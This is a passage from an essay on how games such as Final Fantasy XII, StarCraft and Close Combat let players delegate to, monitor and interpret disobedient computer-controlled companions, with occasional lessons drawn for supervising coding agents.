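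A player who checks one list at a time won't find this mistake, because neither list contains it. Dividing up the work, as many developers do with coding agents, wouldn't help much either, since both characters have to act in the same fight. The *Dragon Age* guide *Scripting* is more cautious, advising players to write few rules for mages and many for warriors and rogues, whose abilities mostly hit a single enemy.

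In *Final Fantasy XII*, a spell called Reverse turns damage into healing and healing into damage, so one character might cast it on Basch to make a powerful enemy's blows restore his health. Game8 warns that if another character has a rule to heal any ally below half health, the healing spell can knock Basch out. If he survives the first spell, the rule will run again, because his health is still below half. A gambit has room for only one condition, so the player can't write "below half health and not Reversed". Game8 advises switching such gambits off when they become dangerous.

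### IF:CARGO: rules in plain language

Menus limit players to conditions that the designers thought of. *IF:CARGO* (Hsu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle game in which players write the rules in their own words. Robots on a grid move straight ahead by default. The player types an IF part and a THEN part, and ChatGPT-5.5 translates them into a fixed format with a condition, an action, a target and optional details such as direction or number of steps.

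The game engine then checks that the game allows the translated rule and, if so, executes it by fixed procedures. The model can still mistranslate a rule, but it never plans a solution or steers a robot. In later levels, a robot can hold several sets of instructions, and when they conflict, it follows the one with the highest priority.

Hsu and colleagues tested the game with 24 people over eight levels. After each level, players rated from 1 to 5 how predictable and controllable the robots were, and how easily they could adjust their solution after a failure. The averages were:

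| Level | Main feature | Attempts | Control | Ease of adjusting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reacting to an event | 1.42 | 4.50 | 4.08 |
| 2 | Reacting to an event | 3.33 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| 3 | Picking up objects | 1.67 | 4.37 | 4.29 |
| 4 | Repeating at intervals | 4.08 | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| 5 | Several robots | 1.04 | 4.67 | 4.54 |
| 6 | Several robots | 4.04 | 3.42 | 3.71 |
| 7 | Rule priority | 3.25 | 3.54 | 3.62 |
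| 8 | Rule priority | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.33 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that timed rules, several robots and rule priority made the game harder to understand and debug, but the results for several robots are less clear. Levels 5 and 6 both had several robots. Level 5 was the easiest level, and nearly everyone solved it on the first try. Level 6 took players almost five times as much thinking and got the lowest score for control. So the number of robots can't have been the whole problem, and the way they had to work together may have mattered more.

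Players found their solutions hardest to adjust on level 8, where rules had priorities. This fits the trouble *Dragon Age* players had with the order of their tactics, but the evidence is weak because the levels also differed as puzzles and individual scores varied widely. The test had no comparison group using menus, so it can't show whether plain language made rule-writing easier or harder.

In the questionnaire afterwards, 16 of the 24 players described the model as a translator. When a robot did something unexpected, 14 said they checked the logic of their own instructions and eight said they rethought the route they had expected. Hsu and colleagues see this as a sign that a narrow role for the model keeps players in charge. That role could also lead players to blame themselves for a bad translation. Hsu and colleagues suggest several improvements, including a preview of the translated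 rule, which would let players tell a bad translation from a mistake in their own instructions.

When asked what would happen without free text, eight players expected less freedom and five expected a weaker sense of achievement, but another five thought they would have less thinking to do. With plain language, people don't have to learn a formal notation, but they still have to decide what should happen first and what should happen when two conditions are true at once.

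### Written rules compared with live orders

A written rule saves time if it runs often enough. If a healing rule takes a minute to write and giving the same order by hand takes three seconds, the player breaks even after 20 uses. Laidlaw reckoned that a thorough player could spend more than 100 hours on *Dragon Age*, so a healing rule will save far more time than it takes to write, while a rule for one unusual monster may never make up the time spent writing it. The player can also write rules outside a fight, when nothing else needs attention. In terms of the fan-out estimate, moving some of the work to those moments lengthens neglect time.

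Rules are predictable in that the same situation leads to the same choice. In GamesRadar's *The men behind Final Fantasy XII*, the game's developers went further and promised that characters with well-made gambits would behave exactly as the player would. That holds only in situations the player anticipated. A writer for Attack of the Fanboy set the character Fran to cast Dark spells whenever three or more enemies were present. This worked until the party met undead enemies, which absorb Dark magic, and the writer had to switch the rule off or change it.

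Some intentions are hard to write as rules. A *Dragon Age* player on the hardest setting complained in the thread that characters used up important abilities before they were needed, and preferred to control everyone by hand. The player wanted to save abilities for something that hadn't happened yet, but a condition checks only the current state of the fight. Adding more rules can also backfire. Prima Games warns that a character with too many contingencies may never get to the main job.

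The biggest disadvantage of rules is that it's hard to find the one that caused a mistake. If a character does something foolish after a live order, the player knows which order it was. But if a healer following rules attacks while an ally is dying, the healing rule may be too low in the list, switched off, or set to a threshold the ally hasn't reached. The healer may also have run out of magic, or another character's rule may have caused the injury. With full lists for a party of three, the player has 36 rules to search.

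*Final Fantasy XII* draws a coloured line from a character to its target, which shows who is acting on whom but not which rule caused the action. In *Talking Dungeon Encounters with Square Enix's Hiroyuki Ito and Hiroaki Kato* (Ronaghan, 2021), Ito says that a battle should let players take in information, make a prediction, try it and learn from the result. With standing orders, the player may have made the prediction hours before the result. A marker that lights up when a rule runs, which Hsu and colleagues propose for their game, would make it much easier to learn from that result. A log of the last few rules would also help, since players are rarely watching the right character when a rule runs.

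### Does the game play itself?

Gambits were already "controversial" when the developers answered questions in GameSpot's *TGS 06* (2006). PC Gamer's *15 years on, Final Fantasy 12's combat system is still the best* describes players who mainly complained that the game seemed to play itself, and who switched off the party leader's gambits to have something to do. The article argues that players do the work before the fight instead of during it.

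The complaint is fair for easy fights. Hartman points out in *A Double-Edged Sword*, an essay on the remaster's music, that a character with the rule "nearest visible enemy: attack" starts fights unprompted. Where enemies are dense enough, the player doesn't need to walk and can win without pressing any buttons, although Ito had hoped to stop players from winning by pressing a single button. The remaster can also run at two or four times normal speed.

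In harder fights, however, Chard and colleagues expect players to keep changing their gambits, because powerful enemies may bring out new attacks partway through. The remaster added a Trial Mode of 100 battles. Katano told Shea (2016), in *The Director And Producer Talk New Improvements*, that the team had made it basically impossible to pass all 100 with the same gambits. Katano was promoting a game that had not yet been released, but his comment shows that the team knew players could get far with a fixed list and designed the mode to prevent that.

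So a good list handles the routine fights and leaves the player with the unusual ones. It also gives a supervisor less to watch. Hartman finds that during repetitive fights a player needs to see only a small map and the characters' health and status. This is efficient, but someone who has had nothing to do for an hour must still notice when the list stops fitting the situation, and the health bars reveal the mistake only after it has done damage.

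*Dragon Age* offered a partial remedy. In *Dragon Age Legends*, a post for the publisher EA, eselby (2011) recalls that players could set triggers that paused the fight and gave them time to decide what to do. Such a trigger is a standing order to call the supervisor, and permission settings in coding tools do a similar job.

A trigger fires only on conditions its author thought to measure. Health is an unusually good measure in a game because almost every serious mistake in a fight eventually lowers someone's health. Software has no single number like that. A failing test comes closest, but code can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing.

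## Commanding dozens of units: StarCraft

A party in *Final Fantasy XII* has three fighters, and the player can usually see all of them. In *StarCraft* (1998) and *StarCraft II* (2010), one player controls dozens of workers, buildings and soldiers scattered across a large map, and gives most of the orders in real time. Workers gather minerals and gas, buildings use these to produce soldiers, and the player aims to destroy the opponent's base.

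The camera in *StarCraft* shows only a small part of the map at a time, as *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) notes of *StarCraft II*. Play is also fast. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) found in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* that *StarCraft II* players made an average of 1,635 moves per game, compared with about 40 in chess.

Soldiers are easy to replace, and players lose some in almost every fight. An order that suits a group of 40 may still be good even if it gets three of them killed, so players have more room for error than when they lead the squad in *Republic Commando*.

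### Which cost each control cuts

Each control reduces the work involved in one or two of four steps: noticing that a unit needs something, choosing it, switching the view to it and giving the order.

With attack-move, the player presses A and clicks on the ground, and the selected soldiers walk there and fight any enemies they meet. In *Game Guide*, Blizzard's introduction to the sequel's controls, Nebu describes it as the main way to move and attack. A plain move order takes only a right-click and is best for retreats. The soldiers keep walking even if enemies ambush them, which Nebu warns can quickly end in a massacre. The riskier order is therefore easier to give, whereas in *Damzel* firing on a citizen took an extra key.

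The player can hold Shift to queue several orders for one unit. A worker can be told to construct a building and then mine minerals, and it will do both without another order. The first game limits the queue to nine orders, according to StarCraft Wiki. Some abilities can also run as standing orders. For example, right-clicking the repair button makes workers repair damage automatically.

A control group is a set of units that the player assigns to a number key. Pressing the key selects the group wherever it is, and pressing it twice moves the camera there. Buildings can form groups too, so a player can train soldiers at home while watching a fight across the map. A group can't mark an empty spot or an enemy base, so Hive Workshop's *General Strategy* recommends using separate keys to save camera positions for those places.

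The minimap, a small picture of the whole map in the corner of the screen, shows units as dots. The player can click on it to move the view or send units somewhere. When something happens off-screen, a voice announces it ("We're under attack!"), and pressing the space bar moves the view there. According to Nebu, pressing it again steps back through up to eight earlier alerts. An icon shows the number of idle workers, and a key selects them one by one.

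| Control | Costs it cuts | What it leaves to the player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack-move | Ordering | Noticing a fight the soldiers can't win |
| Queued orders | Ordering, switching | Cancelling the queue when plans change |
| Control groups | Choosing, switching | Keeping the groups up to date |
| Minimap | Noticing, switching | Working out what the dots are doing |
| Alerts and space bar | Noticing, switching | Deciding which alert matters |
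| Idle-worker icon and key | Noticing, choosing | Finding the worker a useful job |

StarCraft's idle-worker icon is reliable because a worker either has a job or doesn't. A similar icon could show developers when a coding agent is waiting for an answer to a question, but it couldn't count agents that are busy with the wrong task. AgentCraft, a game-style interface for coding agents, already borrows from real-time strategy games.

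### From four units to a whole army

In *Dune II*, the 1992 game that inspired Blizzard's first strategy game, *Warcraft*, a player could select only one unit at a time. Patrick Wyatt, who wrote most of *Warcraft*'s code, recalls in Code of Honor's *The making of Warcraft part 1* that he borrowed a better method from drawing programs, letting players drag a box around a group of units. At first the box could select any number of units, and Wyatt spent hours sending large groups around the map instead of programming.

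After many arguments, the *Warcraft* team capped selection at four units. They wanted players to think about where each unit went instead of throwing a mob into the fight. According to GamesRadar's *The making of Warcraft*, the cap's main advocate was Allen Adham, Blizzard's president. The cap rose to nine in *Warcraft II* and 12 in *StarCraft*. When Blizzard announced *StarCraft II*, PC Gamer reported that the team was testing unlimited selection. In the finished game, a player can put an entire army in one group.

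Suppose a player wants to attack with 60 zerglings, small and fast creatures that fight in swarms. If each control group can hold at most 12 units, the zerglings fill five groups. To order a group to attack, the player presses its number, presses A and clicks on the target. This takes 15 inputs for five groups, but only three if all 60 zerglings are in one group.

This works because all 60 zerglings need the same order. Coding agents on different jobs rarely need the same order, except for ones such as "stop" or "save your work". An army in one group counts as roughly one agent for fan-out, much like a platoon in *Full Spectrum Command*.

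### Does easier control take away skill?

Blizzard's programmers disagreed about how much units should do on their own while making the first *StarCraft*. PCGamesN reports that Wyatt wanted units to act sensibly when the player gave no orders. A colleague wanted them to be dumber, so that players who handled units well would have a bigger advantage. Each kept rewriting the other's code. Wyatt's side seems to have won, because the soldiers fire back at attackers and chase those who retreat.

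Before the sequel came out, fans had a similar argument about selecting several buildings at once. In the first game, players had to select each barracks separately to train soldiers. Critics feared that training many soldiers from anywhere on the map would make the game too simple for professionals. In Shacknews' *StarCraft 2 Update*, Blizzard's community manager Kevin Yu described a compromise in which a player could select three barracks together but had to press M three times to get three marines.

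In GameStar's *Starcraft 2*, lead designer Dustin Browder explained the extra key presses. Blizzard was happy to automate clicks that involved no interesting choice, such as sending each new worker to mine, because it was clear what the player wanted "nine out of ten times". But in an early version, a player could select nine hatcheries (the buildings that produce zerglings and other creatures) and fill the map with zerglings by pressing one key. Asking for a mixed army was very difficult, so players ended up with armies they hadn't really chosen.

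The professional player TLO defended demanding controls in an October 2015 article for Team Liquid, a *StarCraft* community site. The dispute was partly about "injecting", a task that players of one faction must repeat throughout the game to produce more units. Critics called it mindless clicking. TLO replied that no professional does it perfectly, because under attack a player may have to choose between injecting on time and saving a worker. An opponent who keeps the player busy does extra damage by causing missed injections. So deciding when to inject can be difficult, even though the click itself involves no choice.

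One reader replied that depth and complexity are different sources of difficulty, and that TLO was defending too much complexity. David Kim, a designer of the game, also thought easier controls would leave plenty of room for skill. According to Kotaku Australia, he gave the example of a tournament in which two professionals shared control of one base and still made many mistakes, even with twice the attention available. It was only one tournament, but it suggests that having less to manage wouldn't make everyone play perfectly.

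TLO also valued mistakes because they make matches exciting, but that is no reason to keep a work tool difficult. His more useful advice is that weaker players who can't fight and train soldiers at the same time should build six production buildings where a professional would build four. The extra buildings use resources and some will stand idle, but they let the player catch up quickly after neglecting to train soldiers. Similarly, a developer could give each coding agent a spare job to start if it finishes early.

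### What 3,360 replays recorded

Thompson and colleagues studied what separates strong players from weak ones, using one game from each of 3,360 *StarCraft II* players, from Bronze, the lowest league, up to professionals. Replay files record each command and camera movement, so they could measure attention without interrupting the players.

They divided each game into stops, periods when the camera rested on one place and the player did something there. Stops took up about 87% of playing time. For each player they calculated 15 measures, including:

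- the delay between arriving at a place and the first action there, which averaged 0.72 seconds
- how often the player selected units with a control group
- orders given on the minimap
- workers trained per minute
- total actions per minute

They then trained software to distinguish players two leagues apart, such as Bronze and Gold, and ranked the measures by how much the software relied on them. Twelve of the 15 measures helped in at least one of the five comparisons, but only six helped in all five.

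The delay before the first action was among the top two measures in four of the five comparisons. A typical Bronze player took about five seconds per stop, including the move to the next. A professional took about half as long, so they could visit about 24 places a minute instead of 12 and leave each one unattended for less time. Both performed roughly the same number of actions at each stop.

Control groups mattered most at the highest skill levels. Assigning and selecting them were the second and third most useful measures for distinguishing professionals from players in Diamond, two leagues below. Training workers helped distinguish players in the lower leagues, but not Diamond players from professionals. Thompson and colleagues suggest that training workers has become automatic by Diamond, which frees attention.

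Comparing only beginners with professionals would have exaggerated the importance of control groups. In that comparison, selecting groups looked clearly more important than the delay before acting, but the delay mattered more in all four comparisons below professional level. A designer who copied the best players' habits might therefore give beginners the wrong help.

The figures for professionals are also the weakest. The software was 97% accurate at distinguishing Diamond players from professionals, but it could have reached 94% by labeling everyone Diamond, because the sample included only 55 professionals. The improvement was much larger for distinguishing Gold players from Diamond players, from 59% to 79%.

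This evidence doesn't establish that using control groups makes players better. Faster players may find the groups more useful, and long practice could produce both speed and the habit of using groups. Stronger players also face stronger opponents, who give them more to respond to. Thompson and colleagues had only one game per player, so they couldn't observe how anyone changed over time. They point out that researchers could settle some of these questions by randomly assigning players to modified versions of the game.

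Huang et al. (2017) found that top players warm up at the start of matches by selecting and reselecting groups in a meaningless cycle. This habit probably accounts for some of the control-group use that Thompson and colleagues counted. However, Huang et al. also found that top players had routines of their own that helped them under pressure.

A replay records where the camera was but not where the player looked, so it misses glances at the minimap. In *Difference in gaze control ability between low and high skill players*, Jeong, Nakagawa and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of seven experts and nine weaker players of the first *StarCraft*. The experts' eyes moved faster and more often, and covered more of the screen from side to side. With 16 people, this is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that strong players move around the map more quickly.

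*Attention Does Not Affect the Speed of Subjective Time* (2021) used the injecting task in 28,354 replays to study timing. It concluded that attention affects whether people act on their sense of time, rather than how fast time seems to pass. If so, a busy player who misses an injection may still have a good sense of when it was due. A reminder would then help only if it could draw the player's attention away from whatever was keeping them busy.

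### What expert commentators look at

Live commentators at professional *StarCraft II* matches must follow two armies at once and explain them to an audience. In Game Informer's *Creating Starcraft II Was Like Creating A New Sport* (2011), Browder said that artists had to tone down their visual effects so that players, and above all the audience, could follow the action.

Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) wanted to know how software should explain the behaviour of AI systems to people watching in real time. In *How the Experts Do It*, they analysed ten tournament games with 16 commentators working in pairs.

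The commentators could see the whole map, which the players could not, and could open panels of statistics. They almost always kept open a panel showing what each player was building. They used the minimap too often for Dodge and colleagues to count. Just before a fight, they tended to open a list of each side's units. They switched to a single player's view 36 times, mostly to check what that player's scouts had found.

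They rarely consulted measures of past performance, such as units lost, and did so mainly just after a fight. Dodge and colleagues argue that much explanation software wrongly puts performance scores first. For someone supervising coding agents, the equivalent of the commentators' favourite panel would be a list of jobs in progress, with a progress bar for each. The interface could show a chart of completed tasks after a job was over.

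Dodge and colleagues then sorted 1,024 of the commentators' explanations by the question each one answered. Some answered more than one.

| Question | Explanations |
| --- | --- |
| What is happening? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should one play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

The commentators hardly ever explained why things happened, although about 19% of people in an earlier study by other researchers wanted such explanations from software. Dodge and colleagues suggest that the audience may have known the game well enough not to need them, or that the commentators may not have had time, because explaining why means connecting the present to something earlier while new events keep arriving. The study can't distinguish between these reasons, and it didn't test what the audience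 understood. But a supervisor in the middle of a busy session has the same time limit, and may want explanations later, when reviewing the work.

Even experts with a full view of the map missed things. One pair was watching a fight at one player's base while a second fight destroyed a base belonging to the other player. They found out only afterwards and had to work out what had happened. The software had no simple way to jump to fights in progress, so the experts had to move the camera to find them.

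### One minute with two alerts

Players can use the space bar for this, but it has a weakness. Suppose a player has 40 soldiers in group 1 and four barracks in group 4.

- **0:00.** The player presses 1, then A, and clicks on an enemy base on the minimap. The army sets off on a march of half a minute.
- **0:05.** The player presses 4 and then M four times. The barracks start training four marines, and the camera doesn't have to move.
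- **0:15.** The icon shows one idle worker. The player selects the worker and queues a new building followed by mining.
- **0:30.** Off-screen, the army runs into a line of heavy tanks, and an alert sounds.
- **0:34.** A single enemy raider starts shooting at a building in a distant base. A second alert sounds.
- **0:35.** The player presses the space bar, which moves the view to the raider because that alert is newer. The player spends seven seconds finding some soldiers and sending them to deal with it.
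- **0:42.** The player presses 1 twice and sees the army, which has lost a third of its soldiers. A right-click away from the tanks starts the retreat.

The queued orders kept the worker busy, attack-move let the soldiers fight back for 12 seconds without supervision, and pressing 1 twice took the player straight to the army. But attack-move also kept the soldiers in a losing fight because, unlike the tasks in *Full Spectrum Command*, it has no condition for giving up.

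The space bar misled the player because it put the newest alert first, and the older one mattered more. A glance at the minimap would probably have prevented the mistake, because the minimap showed a mass of dots in one place and a single enemy dot in the other.

Players of other strategy games have complained about similar problems. In *Need more notification options*, a thread on the *Age of Empires* forum, one player objects that a wolf attacking a trader sets off the same horn and red circles as a serious attack. Enough of these alerts can turn the whole minimap red. Reducing the number of alerts can be worse. Seleucids, a player of *0 A.D.*, lost an entire army off-screen without a warning and traced the problem to code that blocks new alerts for a while after each one.

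The player in the *Age of Empires* thread suggests quieter sounds and smaller circles when fewer units are involved. This would have helped in the example, though it would sometimes understate the threat from a lone raider killing valuable workers. Designers of coding tools also have to choose how prominent to make each alert, such as when one agent asks permission to read a file while another reports that it has deleted a database.

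During the same minute, the barracks finished their four marines and stopped. This caused no alert, and the idle icon counts only workers. Liquipedia, a reference site for competitive games, describes a routine that would catch such problems. The player checks that workers, then soldiers, then buildings and upgrades are in production, gives orders to the army, scouts the opponent and starts again. The routine takes attention even when nothing is wrong.

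## Companions that refuse or ignore orders: Close Combat, Binary Domain and The Last Guardian

Units in *StarCraft* obey any order they can carry out, so a player who finds an army standing still knows that it hasn't refused to move. Some designers have deliberately given up that certainty by letting units disobey. In *Close Combat*, a 1996 strategy game set in Normandy during the Second World War, a player can order a team of riflemen to cross a field to a barn, and they may stay behind their hedge.

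Soldiers who stand still after an order look the same to the player whatever the reason, but each reason calls for a different response. The soldiers may never have received the order, or may have thought it meant a different barn. A wall may block their way. They may be busy with something more urgent, such as an enemy on their flank, or may refuse because they think the field is too dangerous. They may also have accepted the order and then dropped it when something changed.

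| Cause | Signal that would identify it | What the player can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not received | No acknowledgement, where one follows every order that arrives | Give the order again |
| Misunderstood | An acknowledgement that names the wrong place or target | Correct the order |
| Impossible | The name of the obstacle | Remove it or choose another route |
| Outranked by another priority | The more urgent job, and whether the order will resume after it | Wait or change the priorities |
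| Refused | A clear no, with the reason | Deal with the reason, overrule it or drop the order |
| Lapsed | A notice that the order has ended, and what ended it | Give the order again if it still makes sense |

Silence suggests a lost order only if companions acknowledge every order they receive. If they acknowledge some and ignore others, silence could mean anything in the table. Players often repeat an order to find out, which fixes a lost or lapsed order but doesn't help if a wall is in the way.

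Partial obedience is harder to spot. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Flare Path*, Luke Hughes, who led development of the war game *Burden of Command*, said that soldiers under heavy fire might ignore an order, fail to receive it or carry it out only minimally. They might crawl towards a machine gun when the player wanted them to run. A player who glances at the map sees them moving and assumes they are following the order as intended.

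### Close Combat: frightened soldiers

Keith Zabalaoui, head of the developer Atomic Games, wanted players to experience the uncertainty of real commanders, who can't know what their men will do until they do it. Veterans who advised Atomic on earlier games had repeatedly complained that soldiers in war games behaved unrealistically. Steven Silver of Temple University, who had studied the effects of combat stress, helped the team build a psychological model.

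Microsoft's *Close combat game theory, You lead human beings, not superheroes*, a section of the game's manual, explains that soldiers may obey an order at once, take a while or not respond at all. They may also do something unrelated, such as hide or run away.

Microsoft explains that each order has a strength, which depends on the quality of the side's leaders and rises if the order comes from the player. The soldiers' condition can counteract that strength. The game tracks stressful events, such as an ambush, tank fire or fire from opposite sides, and stress-relieving ones, such as catching an enemy team in the open. Losses and accumulated stress reduce a team's cohesion, its overall ability to fight. Tired soldiers are also less likely to obey orders that require physical effort.

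The player can therefore make a team more likely to obey its next order by resting it, keeping it out of ambushes and placing a good leader nearby.

The screen helps the player more than the soldiers' behaviour does. According to Microsoft, the current order appears in green if the team is following it and in red if the team is acting against it because of battlefield conditions. The text is white if the player has given no order or the team has completed the last one. A second panel lists each soldier's emotional state, such as "Panic" or "Routed", and what he is doing.

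Some of the labels in that panel show whether a soldier can't fire or won't. Microsoft lists "Can't Target" for a target outside a gun's firing arc and "Too Close" for a target too near to shoot. "Bad Shot" means that firing would waste ammunition, and "Conserving" means that the soldier is saving ammunition because he is running low. The game can also show that an order is impossible before the player gives it. When the player chooses a target, a line runs from the team to the target and turns black where something blocks the view.

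Lapsed orders are easier to miss because none of the three text colours is reserved for them. A team cancels its current goal the first time it comes under fire or spots an enemy, according to Microsoft's *General tips*, and also when it loses its leader.

Suppose the riflemen are halfway to the barn when a hidden machine gun opens fire. They automatically drop the order and run for the nearest cover. A player who mistakes this for a refusal may give up on the barn, although the team might well obey a second order. If the player repeats the order and the text turns red, the team is refusing, and the player can then lay smoke across the field or order another team to fire on the machine gun. Repeating the order lets the player tell a dropped order from a refusal, but the player has to do it while the team is under fire.

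Microsoft's *Who's in control?* describes one Close Combat option that makes soldiers always obey and another that removes their fear. Players must choose these options before a battle and can't change back during it. Even obedient soldiers may shoot at a different target if it seems more threatening. According to Microsoft's *Taking other realistic factors into account*, gains made with obedient troops usually come with more casualties and worse team performance. The obedience option is a crude autonomy setting because a player who wants to overrule one refusal has to turn off all refusals.

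### Frustrating, but realistic

Several reviewers enjoyed the disobedience. GameSpot praised soldiers whom a commander "cannot simply order" to charge to their deaths, and mentioned the obedience option for players who found the psychology overwhelming. Stuart Moulder, who worked on the series at Microsoft, said in Spillhistorie.no's *These games were probably doomed as far as being published by us* (2026) that the games generally met their modest sales targets and pleased the hardcore gaming press.

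One of GamesFirst's two *Close Combat* reviewers often went looking for a squad and found that it had run far to the rear, which he called "Frustrating, but realistic". His experience also shows a weakness in the display. The order text may have been red the whole time, but a colour in a list of teams doesn't help a player watching the other end of the battlefield.

In *25 Year Retrospective of the Close Combat Series (part one)*, Baker quotes a harsher reviewer who thought the psychological model was interesting in principle but "frustrating and arbitrary" in practice. Baker replies that this misses the point, because real commanders also find their soldiers' reactions frustrating and seemingly random. This is a good defence of the simulation, but it doesn't answer the complaint about control, because a game can accurately reproduce a commander's confusion and still leave the player unable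 to learn from it.

In PC Gamer's *Close Combat 5 remains a brilliant wargame two decades later*, Steven Messner considers soldiers' refusal to follow orders the game's best feature. When he was ten, he sent his entire army into the middle of a town, as he would have in other strategy games. German squads killed many of the soldiers. The survivors fled or huddled in place, labelled "cowered" or "pinned" on the screen, and he understood what he had done wrong.

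But Messner also wished that the game showed whether a squad was safely behind cover. He could see from the labels that his soldiers were too frightened to move, but he had to guess which wall would make them feel safer. On hilly ground, he couldn't always tell when the terrain blocked a squad's view. Even a sensible refusal looks arbitrary when the player can't see the information behind it.

### Binary Domain: squadmates who hold a grudge

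In *Binary Domain*, a 2012 shooter from Sega, the player leads a squad against an army of robots. Sato, the game's director, explains in *The role of 'Consequence' in Binary Domain* that a player with one controller can't steer squadmates and fight at the same time, but can instead speak orders such as "Charge!" or "Cover me!" into a microphone. Sato also gave squadmates a level of trust in the player, and they may refuse orders when that trust is low.

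A player loses squadmates' trust by repeatedly shooting them or giving bad orders. Sega's trailer, quoted in Gematsu's *Binary Domain trailer explains consequence system* (2011), also lists inappropriate comments and putting the squad in danger as ways to lose trust. A player earns trust through good tactics and by working with each squadmate's way of fighting. Squadmates also make requests, and GameSpot's *E3 2011* (2011) reports that a player who ignores them loses trust.

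Conversations between fights also affect trust. Sato mentions replies ranging from "I love you" to "You idiot". The same remark may please one squadmate and annoy another, because Sega gave each a different personality. Squadmates who highly trust the player may suggest tactics as well as obey orders, according to CinemaBlend's *Binary Domain Consequences Trailer Has Trust Issues*.

Before Binary Domain came out, a Sega manager showed Kotaku Australia the same battle twice, first with squadmates who had very little trust in the player. Kotaku Australia warned that a mistreated squad might not "hear" a call for help, or might answer a request for healing with "Sorry, we're all busy".

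This is a believable way for resentful people to behave, but it is about the least useful signal the designers could have chosen, because the squadmates disguise a refusal as one of the other causes in the table. "We're busy" suggests that the order will work later. Pretending not to hear suggests that the order never arrived, which can happen in a game with speech recognition. The player may therefore repeat the order more loudly when the remedy is to stop shooting the squad.

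Players can narrow down the cause by giving the order with the gamepad, which doesn't rely on speech recognition. If squadmates ignore that too, the microphone isn't the problem. A reply such as "Not after you shot me" would make this test unnecessary, because it would show the same resentment and make the reason much clearer.

The trust level also makes it hard to tell why a squadmate refuses an order. A squadmate who won't provide covering fire may object to the plan, to a stray bullet ten minutes earlier or to an insult from before the mission. Changing the plan helps only if the plan is the reason for the refusal.

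A critic at Gameranx first thought Binary Domain's trust system and speech recognition were gimmicks that had nothing to do with shooting robots, and wrote that the software "theoretically" let players bark orders. By the end, both had deepened the critic's attachment to the characters. Sato had hoped for something like this, and described a game in which players create their own drama by how they talk to the squad. This helped the story, but it doesn't show that the squad became easier to command.

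### The Last Guardian: a creature in no hurry

*The Last Guardian* (2016) has only one companion. The player controls a small boy trapped in a ruin with Trico, a feathered creature the size of a house that behaves something like a cat. Trico can leap gaps and fight guards that the boy can't. The player can make the boy call, point and gesture to Trico, but never controls Trico directly.

Fumito Ueda, the game's director, told Attack of the Fanboy that he wanted players to feel that Trico was "a real, living being". He was still adjusting the creature's behaviour a few months before release. According to GamingBolt's *The Last Guardian Dev Still "Fine-Tuning Trico's Behaviours", "Lot of Learning" Involved* (2016), he wanted to avoid both a character that the player fully controls, which becomes a pet, and one that the player can't control at all, which becomes a nuisance.

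The player sees Trico sometimes obey immediately and sometimes take its time. Vice's *Discussing The Last Guardian with Director Fumito Ueda* describes this as infuriating at first, particularly when Trico failed to save the boy from a dangerous jump. The irritation faded when the writer realised that the boy was not Trico's master.

Trico's clearest refusals involve large glass eyes, which frighten the creature. It won't go past one until the boy gets rid of it. The player can see both the fear and its cause, which is often enough to work out what to do. Although Trico can't speak, its behavior explains the refusal better than a squadmate's "busy" does.

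The delays are harder to interpret because they come in the middle of puzzles. If the solution is for Trico to jump to a high ledge, the player may point at the ledge and then watch Trico look around and scratch for 15 seconds. A player who takes the delay as a sign that the plan is wrong will abandon the right answer. The game has no icons to confirm that a plan is correct, and the Vice writer describes reading the situation and hoping that Trico's attention hasn't wandered.

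If Trico briefly acknowledged an order, for example by turning its head towards the ledge, the player would know to wait. Trico wouldn't have to be any more obedient. Real animals often give such signs, so adding them wouldn't make Trico less lifelike.

Critics disagreed about whether *The Last Guardian* was worth the patience it required. Philip Kollar, reviewing the game for Polygon, thought that Trico made a convincing cat and that this was terrible for the player, who often could only call and wait. The magazine *Edge*, in GamesRadar's *The Last Guardian's divisive design*, conceded that players would need to be patient but argued that the game gives them fair warning. Both describe the same behaviour, but they disagree about whether players have come to complete tasks or to live alongside an animal.

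### Daikatana: disobedience by accident

The sidekicks in *Daikatana*, a shooter released in 2000, were unintentionally difficult. John Romero, one of the creators of *Doom*, designed the game around a hero with two computer-controlled partners, Superfly Johnson and Mikiko Ebihara. Cracked's *5 Things We Learned Making The Biggest Flop In Game History* quotes *Time* magazine's prediction that sidekicks would be a "bold departure" and help turn games into "immersive dramas".

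The finished sidekicks got stuck on scenery, stood in doorways and wandered into danger. The game's rules made these faults worse, because the player lost if either sidekick died and couldn't leave a level without them. A partner stuck behind a door could therefore keep the player from moving on. In *Republic Commando*, by comparison, the squad can revive fallen members, and the player can do almost any job personally.

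TheXboxHub's *Looking back to 2000 and the hilariously bad Daikatana* counts the sidekicks among the game's central gimmicks and its many mistakes. TechRadar's *John Romero's right* is more positive about the game and says it improves greatly when the story reaches ancient Greece, partly because that episode involves much less "sidekick-shepherding". Modders have been trying to fix the two sidekicks' behaviour since the game came out. The developers switched game engines partway through development and lost much of their team, which must have left little time to program basic sidekick behaviour such as using doors.

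Superfly and Trico might look much the same when they stand still for ten seconds, but players can reasonably draw different conclusions. Trico's pauses fit a creature with its own interests, so a patient player expects them to end. Superfly is supposed to be a trained fighter who wants to help, and nothing about his character explains why he would stand in a doorway. The player soon decides that the software is broken and starts planning around it.

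Designing a companion to disobey can also hide faults. If a programming error stops Trico from finding a path to a ledge, the player may well blame the creature's mood. This protects the illusion in a game, but a user who made the same assumption about a work robot would leave the fault unreported.

### When a refusal is worth having

Refusal can make a companion believable, and it can also stop a bad order. Baker notes that the suicidal charges common in other strategy games are nearly impossible in *Close Combat*, because units won't advance across open ground against a dug-in enemy. But a player who can't predict or understand refusals can't make a plan that depends on anyone else.

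The usefulness of a companion's refusals depends on how often they are right. Suppose a player gives 100 orders, 20 of which are mistakes. A careful companion refuses 16 of the 20 bad orders and 8 of the 80 good ones. Two-thirds of its 24 refusals are justified, so the player should take each one seriously.

Now suppose a resentful companion refuses half of all orders, whatever their quality. That makes 50 refusals, of which 10 are justified. Bad orders make up one in five of the refused orders, the same share as among all orders, so the player learns nothing about an order from its refusal. Low-trust squadmates in *Binary Domain* are probably somewhere in between. They may refuse because of an old insult, but the player they distrust may also give a lot of bad orders.

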